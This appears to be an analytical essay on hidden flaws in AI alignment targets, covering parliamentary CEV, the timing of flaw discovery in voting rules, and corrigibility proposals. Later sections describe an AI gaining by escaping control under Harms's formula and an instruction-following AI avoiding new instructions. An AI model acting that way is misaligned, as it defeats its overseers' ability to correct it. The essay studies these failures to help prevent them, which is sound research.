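Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on the LessWrong copy of his *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The page was last updated on 19 August 2023, so he must have added the note by then. He supposes that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Under the random-dictator baseline, the others' fallback is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so they would rather get nothing, and the 1 per cent can take the entire future. He calls this more than enough reason to reject the baseline, and adds that anyone who can't reliably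 spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The action lag was therefore months at most, if rejecting the baseline counts as action. But the note contains no replacement for the baseline, so the page still has no complete aggregation rule.

The Arbital page already suggested a safeguard, a yes-or-no vote on the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who built the AI. If the vote is no, the AI tries again without anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. That should exclude the fanatics, but only if the vote rejects the bad result. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay had also considered a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the outcome and could stop it. Cederborg replies that any safeguard might fail, and that a safeguard that would work equally well with any target gives little help in choosing between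 targets.

Another response to Cederborg is that a written description of CEV is only a provisional stand-in for the right answer. On this view, a version that leads to disaster is a badly constructed CEV, and the designers should keep the AI open to correction while they look for a better one. This is a fair defence of the general aim, since one bad draft does not show that every draft will be bad. But if "CEV" means whatever turns out to be right, no example could count against it, and designers cannot use the term to decide what to build. Cederborg also worries that an AI might follow the draft literally.

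### A limit on preferences about other people

Cederborg proposes a different repair. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless it expressed concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatic's delegate could then no longer vote to harm the others, so their delegates would not have to make concessions to prevent it.

This rule works in the example with 1,000 people, but a lot depends on the wording. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, which looks like concern for his well-being. Someone has to decide whose idea of well-being counts. The rule could also block reasonable wishes. If Steve is violent, his neighbours may want the AI to restrain him, and he may not approve. They could restate this as a wish for their own safety, but fanatics could restate their wishes too, for instance as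 a wish to live in a world where no heresy goes unpunished.

The limit also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates and torments vast numbers of new minds that a heretic cares about. A preference about those minds is not obviously a preference about the heretic, and the minds have no delegates.

Yudkowsky's essay objects more generally to building in individual protections from the start. He considered an AI that would serve each person's volition separately, and rejected it as a starting point because no later collective decision could undo it. The programmers would have to define an individual, and the rules between individuals, correctly on the first attempt. The same objection applies to Cederborg's limit if nobody can change it later, and the limit offers less protection if a majority can.

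### Does the problem affect every AI that serves a group?

The 2023 post extends the argument to any AI that does what a group wants, including one that follows a majority vote. Cederborg argues that in such a system, billions of other people decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, and Steve has no meaningful say. In 2025 Cederborg applied this argument to several related proposals. An AI that did what a man called Gregg wanted might destroy all his cells if he wanted to exist as a computer program instead. Cederborg says an AI that serves humanity could likewise be terrible for individual people, because a group and its members are different kinds of thing.

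One of these proposals would let the parliament consider only changes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no AI. This removes the lottery, but it gives every fanatic a veto as well as every heretic. Cederborg imagines Bob, who would rather have no AI than one that fails to punish heretics. If even one heretic objects to punishment, no change is acceptable to both, and the parliament has nothing to vote on. A critic replied that both sides might accept a deal if the AI could offer them enough other benefits, and that Bob might change his mind after extrapolation. Cederborg answered that for some people no benefit would make up for an unethical AI controlling the world, and that one such person among billions would be enough to prevent a deal.

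Other critics doubted that anyone would build these systems. They expected developers to make AI that follows instructions, and wanted researchers to concentrate on the flaws of that goal. Cederborg responded that people might later use such an AI to build one that serves humanity as a whole, which is roughly the order Arbital recommends. Another critic thought that any method of combining thousands of people's values depends on its designer's values, so the result would reflect the designer's idea of a good society.

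The general claim, that an AI serving a group would probably be disastrous for its members, is weaker than the argument against the parliament. One fanatic in 1,000 has power in the parliament only because of the random-dictator baseline, and would have none under a majority vote. A majority could still decide to hurt a minority, so Cederborg is right that neither rule guarantees an individual protection. But the likelihood of disaster also depends on how many people would still want to hurt others after extrapolation. A group might even choose to give everyone firm rights. Cederborg would not call an AI with such rights built in from the start a group AI, so the general claim is partly a matter of definition.

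## How long might a flaw in an alignment target survive scrutiny?

The parliamentary version of CEV had been public for seven years when Cederborg noticed that it gives power to people who want to hurt others. One case is little to go on when estimating how long the next flaw might last, but voting rules, seat formulas and reward models supply 22 more with dates:

| Rule | Flaw | Proposed or adopted | First known notice | Detection lag (years) | Action lag (years) | What found it |
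|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Irrelevant options can change the winner | 1770 | 1788 | 18 | Adopted anyway in 1796 | A rival's counterexample |
| Jefferson's method | Favours large states | 1792 | By 1832 | 40 or less | 10 or more | Results of several censuses |
| Hamilton's method | Alabama paradox | 1792 | 1881 | 89 | 20 in practice, 30 in law | Repeated calculation |
| Hamilton's method | New-states paradox | 1792 | 1907 | 115 | – | Recalculation for a new state |
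| Geneva's election method | Can miss the Condorcet winner | 1793 | 1794 | 1 | – | A critic's counterexample |
| Borda count at the Institut de France | Rewards tactical voting | 1796 | By 1800 | 4 or less | 4 or less | Voters using the rule |
| Instant runoff | Can reject the Condorcet winner | 1865 | By 1794 | 0 | Still in use | Analysis before anyone proposed the rule |
| Instant runoff | Lacks monotonicity | 1865 | 1973 | 108 | Still in use | Proof about a class of rules |
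| Instant runoff | No-show paradox | 1865 | 1983 | 118 | Still in use | New axiom |
| Thiele's sequential rule | Can leave a large group unrepresented | 1895 | 2014 | 119 | – | New axiom |
| Hill's method | Favours small states | 1911 | By 1915 | 4 or less | Still in use | Repeated calculation |
| Votes in the EEC Council | Luxembourg powerless on Commission proposals | 1957 | 1976 | 19 | – | Counting possible coalitions |
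| German seat allocation | A party can gain a seat by losing votes | 1957 | 1994 | 37 | 19 | Recalculated election result |
| Dodgson's rule, automatic version | Lacks monotonicity | 1973 | 1977 | 4 | – | Comparison with axioms |
| Ranked pairs | No-show paradox | 1987 | 1988 | 1 | – | Proof about a class of rules |
| Ranked pairs | Clones can matter when majorities are equal | 1987 | 1989 | 2 | 0 | The designer and a co-author |
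| Schwartz's tournament rule | Lacks monotonicity | 1990 | 2013 | 23 | – | Probabilistic proof |
| German electoral law of 2011 | A party can gain a seat if supporters stay at home | 2011 | 2011 | 0 | 1 | Critics' recalculation |
| Parliamentary CEV | Gives power to people who want to hurt others | 2016 | 2023 | 7 | Under 1 | Adversarial reading |
| Reward models in RLHF | Can contradict the majority | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | Still in use | Voting theory |
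| Reward models in RLHF | Sensitive to near-duplicates | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | Still in use | Voting theory |
| Reward models in RLHF | Can overrule a unanimous preference | 2017 | 2024 | 7 | Still in use | Voting theory |
| Method of Equal Shares | Result can be outside the core | 2020 | 2020 | 0 | Still in use | The designers' own counterexample |

A dash means that the rule was not in use or that no response is on record. Some detection lags may be overestimated, because someone may have noticed the flaw before the first known record.

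### When to start the clock

The lag for the Alabama paradox depends on which dates one accepts. WhyDoMath puts the adoption of Hamilton's method in 1852, two years later than other histories, and the first observation may date from 1871, when Rhode Island's seats were in question:

| Starting date | Years until 1871 | Years until 1881 |
|---|---|---|
| 1792, the vetoed bill | 79 | 89 |
| 1850, the law | 21 | 31 |
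| 1852, WhyDoMath's date for adoption | 19 | 29 |

The flaw therefore went undetected for about 90 years after the method was proposed and about 30 years after it was adopted. For more than half a century before adoption, Congress was not using the method and had little reason to study it, and the flaw could not have deprived a state of a seat.

If nobody can change a rule after adopting it, finding a flaw helps only before adoption. Four of the flaws in the table were known before an institution adopted the rule: the Borda count's sensitivity to irrelevant options, instant runoff's rejection of Condorcet winners, the bias in Hill's method, and the failure of the Method of Equal Shares. In all four cases the institution adopted the rule anyway. This shows that an early warning can fail to change a decision. It doesn't show that people would ignore a catastrophic flaw, because they could live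 with these four.

### Why the average is not a forecast

If we use the upper figure wherever the table gives a limit, the mean detection lag is about 32 years and the median is seven. If we instead count from 1850 for Hamilton's method, 1876 for Dodgson's rule and 2009 for Bostrom's parliament, the mean barely changes, but the median doubles to 14 years.

Neither number predicts how long an undiscovered flaw will last, because the table contains only flaws that somebody found. This distorts the recent rows most. A flaw in a method from 2017, such as RLHF, can be in the table only if somebody found it within nine years. If RLHF has another flaw that stays hidden until 2100, its lag will be 83 years, but the table can't include it yet. Of the ten flaws in rows that start in 1973 or later, only the one in Schwartz's rule took more than seven years to find. People may now find flaws much faster,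 since far more people study voting rules than in 1865, but these short lags don't establish that they do.

The table is also biased in the other direction, towards long survival times, because a flaw that lasted a century is likely to become well known, while one that a colleague spotted in a draft usually leaves no record. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, met the same problem when they studied how long conjectures stay open. A magazine had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 per cent chance that P versus NP, an open question in computer science, would be settled by 2024. Readers objected that the estimate left out every problem still unsolved.

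Hisano and Sornette studied how long mathematical conjectures take to be solved, using 144 from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 were solved and 84 still open. A simple model in which each open conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year fitted most of the data, and implied an average wait of 100 years. It gave a 41 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. But three other kinds of curve fitted about as well, and the list probably omitted many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades, because those seldom become famous. They concluded that the data were too poor for a meaningful forecast. Growth in the number of mathematicians also hid the pattern they were looking for.

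That growth matters because finding a flaw depends on how much checking people do, not on how many years pass. Suppose that finding a certain flaw takes 50 person-years of careful checking. One full-time critic would need 50 years, and 50 critics would need one year. A field that starts with one critic and grows by 2 per cent a year would need about 35 years. Few people examined Bostrom's parliament closely before 2023, so it may have received very little checking in its seven years as an alignment target.

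### Counting the rules with no known flaw

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how long an event takes to happen when it has not yet happened in every case. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, so the researchers count each one as having survived at least until the study ended. A rule with no known flaw can similarly be counted as having survived scrutiny at least until now.

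Suppose that people have proposed eight rules. Critics found flaws in four of them, after 2, 6, 20 and 36 years. The other four have no known flaw after 5, 10, 30 and 50 years. At each discovery, the standard estimate multiplies the share of rules still without a known flaw by the fraction that survived that moment:

| Years since proposal | Rules still under observation | Flaws found | Share with no known flaw afterwards |
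|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 73% × 3/4 = 55% |
| 36 | 2 | 1 | 55% × 1/2 = 27% |

The number under observation falls by more than one between rows because some unfinished cases drop out. For example, there is no sixth-year data for the five-year-old rule.

The four known flaws took 16 years on average to find. But when the rules in which no one has yet found a flaw are included, more than half of the rules have no known flaw after 20 years, and more than a quarter have none after 36.

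Applying this to real rules would require a list of every rule anyone has proposed, including forgotten ones, and a fixed definition of a flaw. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for ranking three or more options violates at least one of Arrow's conditions, so a rule can have "no known flaw" only relative to a particular list of properties. The most worrying flaws are violations of properties that nobody has listed. A rule with no recorded flaws might be sound, or it might just have had few readers.

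There are also too few cases among alignment targets to estimate the average lag before a flaw is discovered. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, a single lag of seven years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of about two years to about 280.

Ten years without finding a flaw in an alignment target are more reassuring if people were looking hard for one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a target has a serious flaw, and that critics would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each year. After ten years without a discovery, the chance that the flaw exists is still 37 per cent. If critics would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that it exists is 47 per cent.

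Software security has data closer to what survival analysis needs. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to a program's maker. Around 40 per cent of them were still secret, according to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, but describes the collection as small and possibly unusual. That figure does not transfer to alignment targets, because it measures how long a flaw stays secret after one group has found it, and nobody is known to keep a private collection of flaws in such targets.

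Another method estimates how many flaws remain, instead of how many years they might survive, by having two critics examine the same target separately. Suppose one finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws, so perhaps that critic finds half of all flaws, which would make ten in total. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. If only one flaw appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 30 in total, with 20 still to find. This method assumes that the critics work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Critics with the same training tend to overlook the same flaws, so the true number could be much higher.

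### What elections have that an AI may lack

Repeated elections give people many chances to notice a flaw, but instant runoff's failure of monotonicity went unnoticed through a century of voting.

Repetition is more useful for repairing a flaw. The losers of an election can complain, courts can order a new law, and the next election can run under different rules. Germany could tolerate one more election under its flawed law because the flaw would misallocate only a few seats. Some electoral harm is irreversible. The presidential election of 1876 would have gone the other way if Congress had followed its own formula, and nobody reran it, but the country could still change the formula for later elections.

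Whether people could repair an AI's target depends on how they set it. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, distinguishes three arrangements:

| Type of target | How it works | If somebody finds a flaw after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Static | People choose the AI's values once | The flaw stays |
| Semi-static | People choose once how the AI will update its values, as in CEV | The AI's values may change, but a flaw in the updating procedure stays |
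| Fully dynamic | People can always change the target | People can repair it, if they notice and agree |

Today's language models are closest to the last row, since their developers can correct a reward model before training the next version. Juggins warns that developers could lose this ability without anyone deciding to give it up. If an AI becomes too capable for its developers' training methods to change, the last target they gave it becomes permanent.

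A dynamic target also needs somebody to decide on the changes. Juggins describes a proposal by the AI researcher Jan Leike in which small groups of citizens would deliberate about questions of value, and an AI trained on their discussions would simulate many more such groups. The groups would need their own aggregation rule to reach decisions, and that rule may also have flaws, but people would have repeated chances to see its results.

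A powerful AI would also test its rule more severely than an election does. Voters choose among a few candidates with limited powers, while an AI might choose among all the outcomes it could bring about, including ones no candidate could offer. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, by Cederborg and Chi Nguyen (2024), illustrates this with an AI that always picks the Condorcet winner. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Hurting them as much as possible then beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI does it.

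A rule's good record in elections is weak evidence about how it would behave as an alignment target. Electing the Condorcet winner is one of the most respected aims in voting theory, and real majorities do oppress minorities. But oppression usually takes effort and carries risks for the oppressors, and a real majority seldom agrees about everything. An AI could remove the need for that effort, and extrapolating people's wishes might produce the agreement.

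### Does AI shorten the search?

AI can now find some flaws far faster than people can. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but cannot be undone.

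The counterexample is 216 characters long, and a mathematician can check it by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. An OpenAI researcher said that an internal OpenAI model had independently found essentially the same one. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, was not surprised, because machines can check polynomials in numbers too large for people. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that such a search still takes insight.

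Keller had stated exactly what a counterexample would look like, so this search had a precise goal. When Becker and colleagues and GPT-6 Astra proved that the core is never empty, they too were answering a question that researchers had already posed precisely. Flaws that can be specified this precisely will probably be found much faster than they were in the past. If somebody proposed instant runoff today and asked whether it was monotonic, a computer could produce a counterexample almost at once.

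By contrast, a program could not have tested for the flaw in parliamentary CEV before 2023, because nobody had written down a condition such as "wanting to hurt other people should not increase a person's influence".

AI models may also help think of such conditions. A language model can describe the worst kind of participant, as Cederborg did, and can do so thousands of times. No result suggests that current models would be bad at this. The main idea of the core proof came from a model, so Cederborg and Nguyen's 2024 view is out of date. They thought AI was better suited to tasks with plenty of data, short horizons and little conceptual work.

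There is still no direct evidence that a model can spot a flaw whose defining property nobody has stated. Testing a current model on Bostrom's parliament would prove little, because descriptions of the flaw have been online since 2023 and are probably in its training data. A better test would use new rules with deliberate, undisclosed flaws. It would also measure how many flaws the models miss, which the historical record cannot show. A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, so they would not count as a thousand independent critics.

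### The case for starting now

Cederborg and Nguyen argue that people should not put off analysing alignment targets until better tools arrive. They focus on what they call a Sovereign AI, a powerful system that acts on its own instead of following orders. Many researchers expect to build an obedient AI first and use it to stop rival projects, which would leave plenty of time to choose a target for a Sovereign AI.

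The essay's main objection is that the people in control might still be in a hurry. A coalition of governments could fall apart, or a leader's term could be about to end. A majority losing support might prefer to launch its favourite target while it still can. They would use the best target available, including any flaws nobody had found. Increasing human intelligence might not help in time either, because people who are good at making an AI pursue a target are not necessarily good at finding flaws in it.

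Another objection is that an AI assistant helping a group get what it wants needs some way to handle disagreements within the group, including disagreements about how to handle disagreements. Choosing that method settles much of the question the assistant was meant to help with. This is a serious problem for an assistant that recommends a target, but less serious for one that only looks for flaws, because people can check each flaw for themselves. The essay accepts that a carefully built assistant could speed up the work.

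A critic can look for flaws in an alignment target without knowing what a good target would be. Cederborg and Nguyen think the risk from parliamentary CEV mostly disappeared once Yudkowsky's note described the problem, because anyone planning to build parliamentary CEV would probably read the note. The four rules that institutions adopted despite known flaws are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, although none of those flaws threatened a disaster.

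Critics can also rule out many targets at once by identifying a property that any acceptable target must have. Cederborg proposes that each person should have a meaningful say in which preferences about them the AI adopts. If a target clearly lacks this property, critics can reject it without finding an example of how it would go wrong. But it is often unclear whether a target has the property, and a target that has it may still be unsafe.

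The essay's argument requires only a plausible route to a rushed launch. The essay describes several but does not show that any of them is likely. In 2024 Cederborg and Nguyen knew of nobody who worked full time on finding such flaws, so even a small project would have been a large increase. That makes a good case for some work now, but a weaker one for moving many researchers away from other problems. One commenter on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* likewise supported the work but doubted that current safety researchers should switch to it. The commenter also expected governments and armed forces to be very reluctant to hand power irreversibly to any AI.

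### Keep the AI correctable, or never fix its target

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that an AI's overriding aim should be to help particular people guide, correct and control it. If this worked, people could repair a flaw in the AI's other goals after discovering it, as they can with an election law. The people in control would still need a rule for settling their own disagreements, but it would belong to a human institution, and they could change it.

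An alignment target can have hidden flaws too. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* points out that an AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to avoid receiving a new one, which could stop it from finishing.

About a year after publishing a formula meant to measure how much power a person has over the AI, Max Harms, one of the two proponents, found a worse problem in it while working on a toy example. The formula used a randomly chosen set of values to judge two outcomes, one in which the person's actions expressed those values and one in which the actions expressed the person's own. The AI's score was the value of the first outcome minus the value of the second. The AI could therefore raise its score by making the second outcome terrible, and that outcome is the one that normally happens, since people usually act on their own values. Few people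 had checked the mathematics, and none of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the problem.

A hopeful reply is that the alignment target does not have to be exactly right, because a nearly correctable AI would know that people would want it to be more correctable and might help them make it so. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this. An AI with a formula like Harms's first one would not help, since it would gain by escaping control.

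Some researchers want proofs instead. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five separate aims in strict order of priority, including deferring to people, keeping its off switch available and telling the truth. Nayebi proves that such an AI stays correctable in a mathematical model of a person deciding whether to switch it off. As with a voting axiom, the proof covers only the properties its author stated, and a real AI might not fit the model. Practical evidence is limited so far. According to the notes to Wilbin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested correctability as a sole aim, whether by training a model or by building a benchmark.

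Another commenter on the 2024 essay expected real alignment targets to develop from documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Developers revise these documents, so a flaw need not be permanent. Cederborg replied with a question about Bob, who asks an AI for a fact that would overturn his moral beliefs. A plain answer would change him in one way, a vaguer answer would change him in another, and a refusal would upset him. A rule requiring the AI to inform people without trying to change their minds has to specify which of these responses is allowed.

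A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, gave a more radical reply that nobody should ever build a Sovereign AI, preferring to keep powerful systems in secure laboratories where scientists could use them for research. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* answers that the important question is whether somebody might build one anyway. If so, showing that a particular target would lead to disaster could persuade its designers to stop. People who oppose all such projects could therefore work on this with people who want one soon, just as people who disagree about lockdowns could work together on a vaccine.
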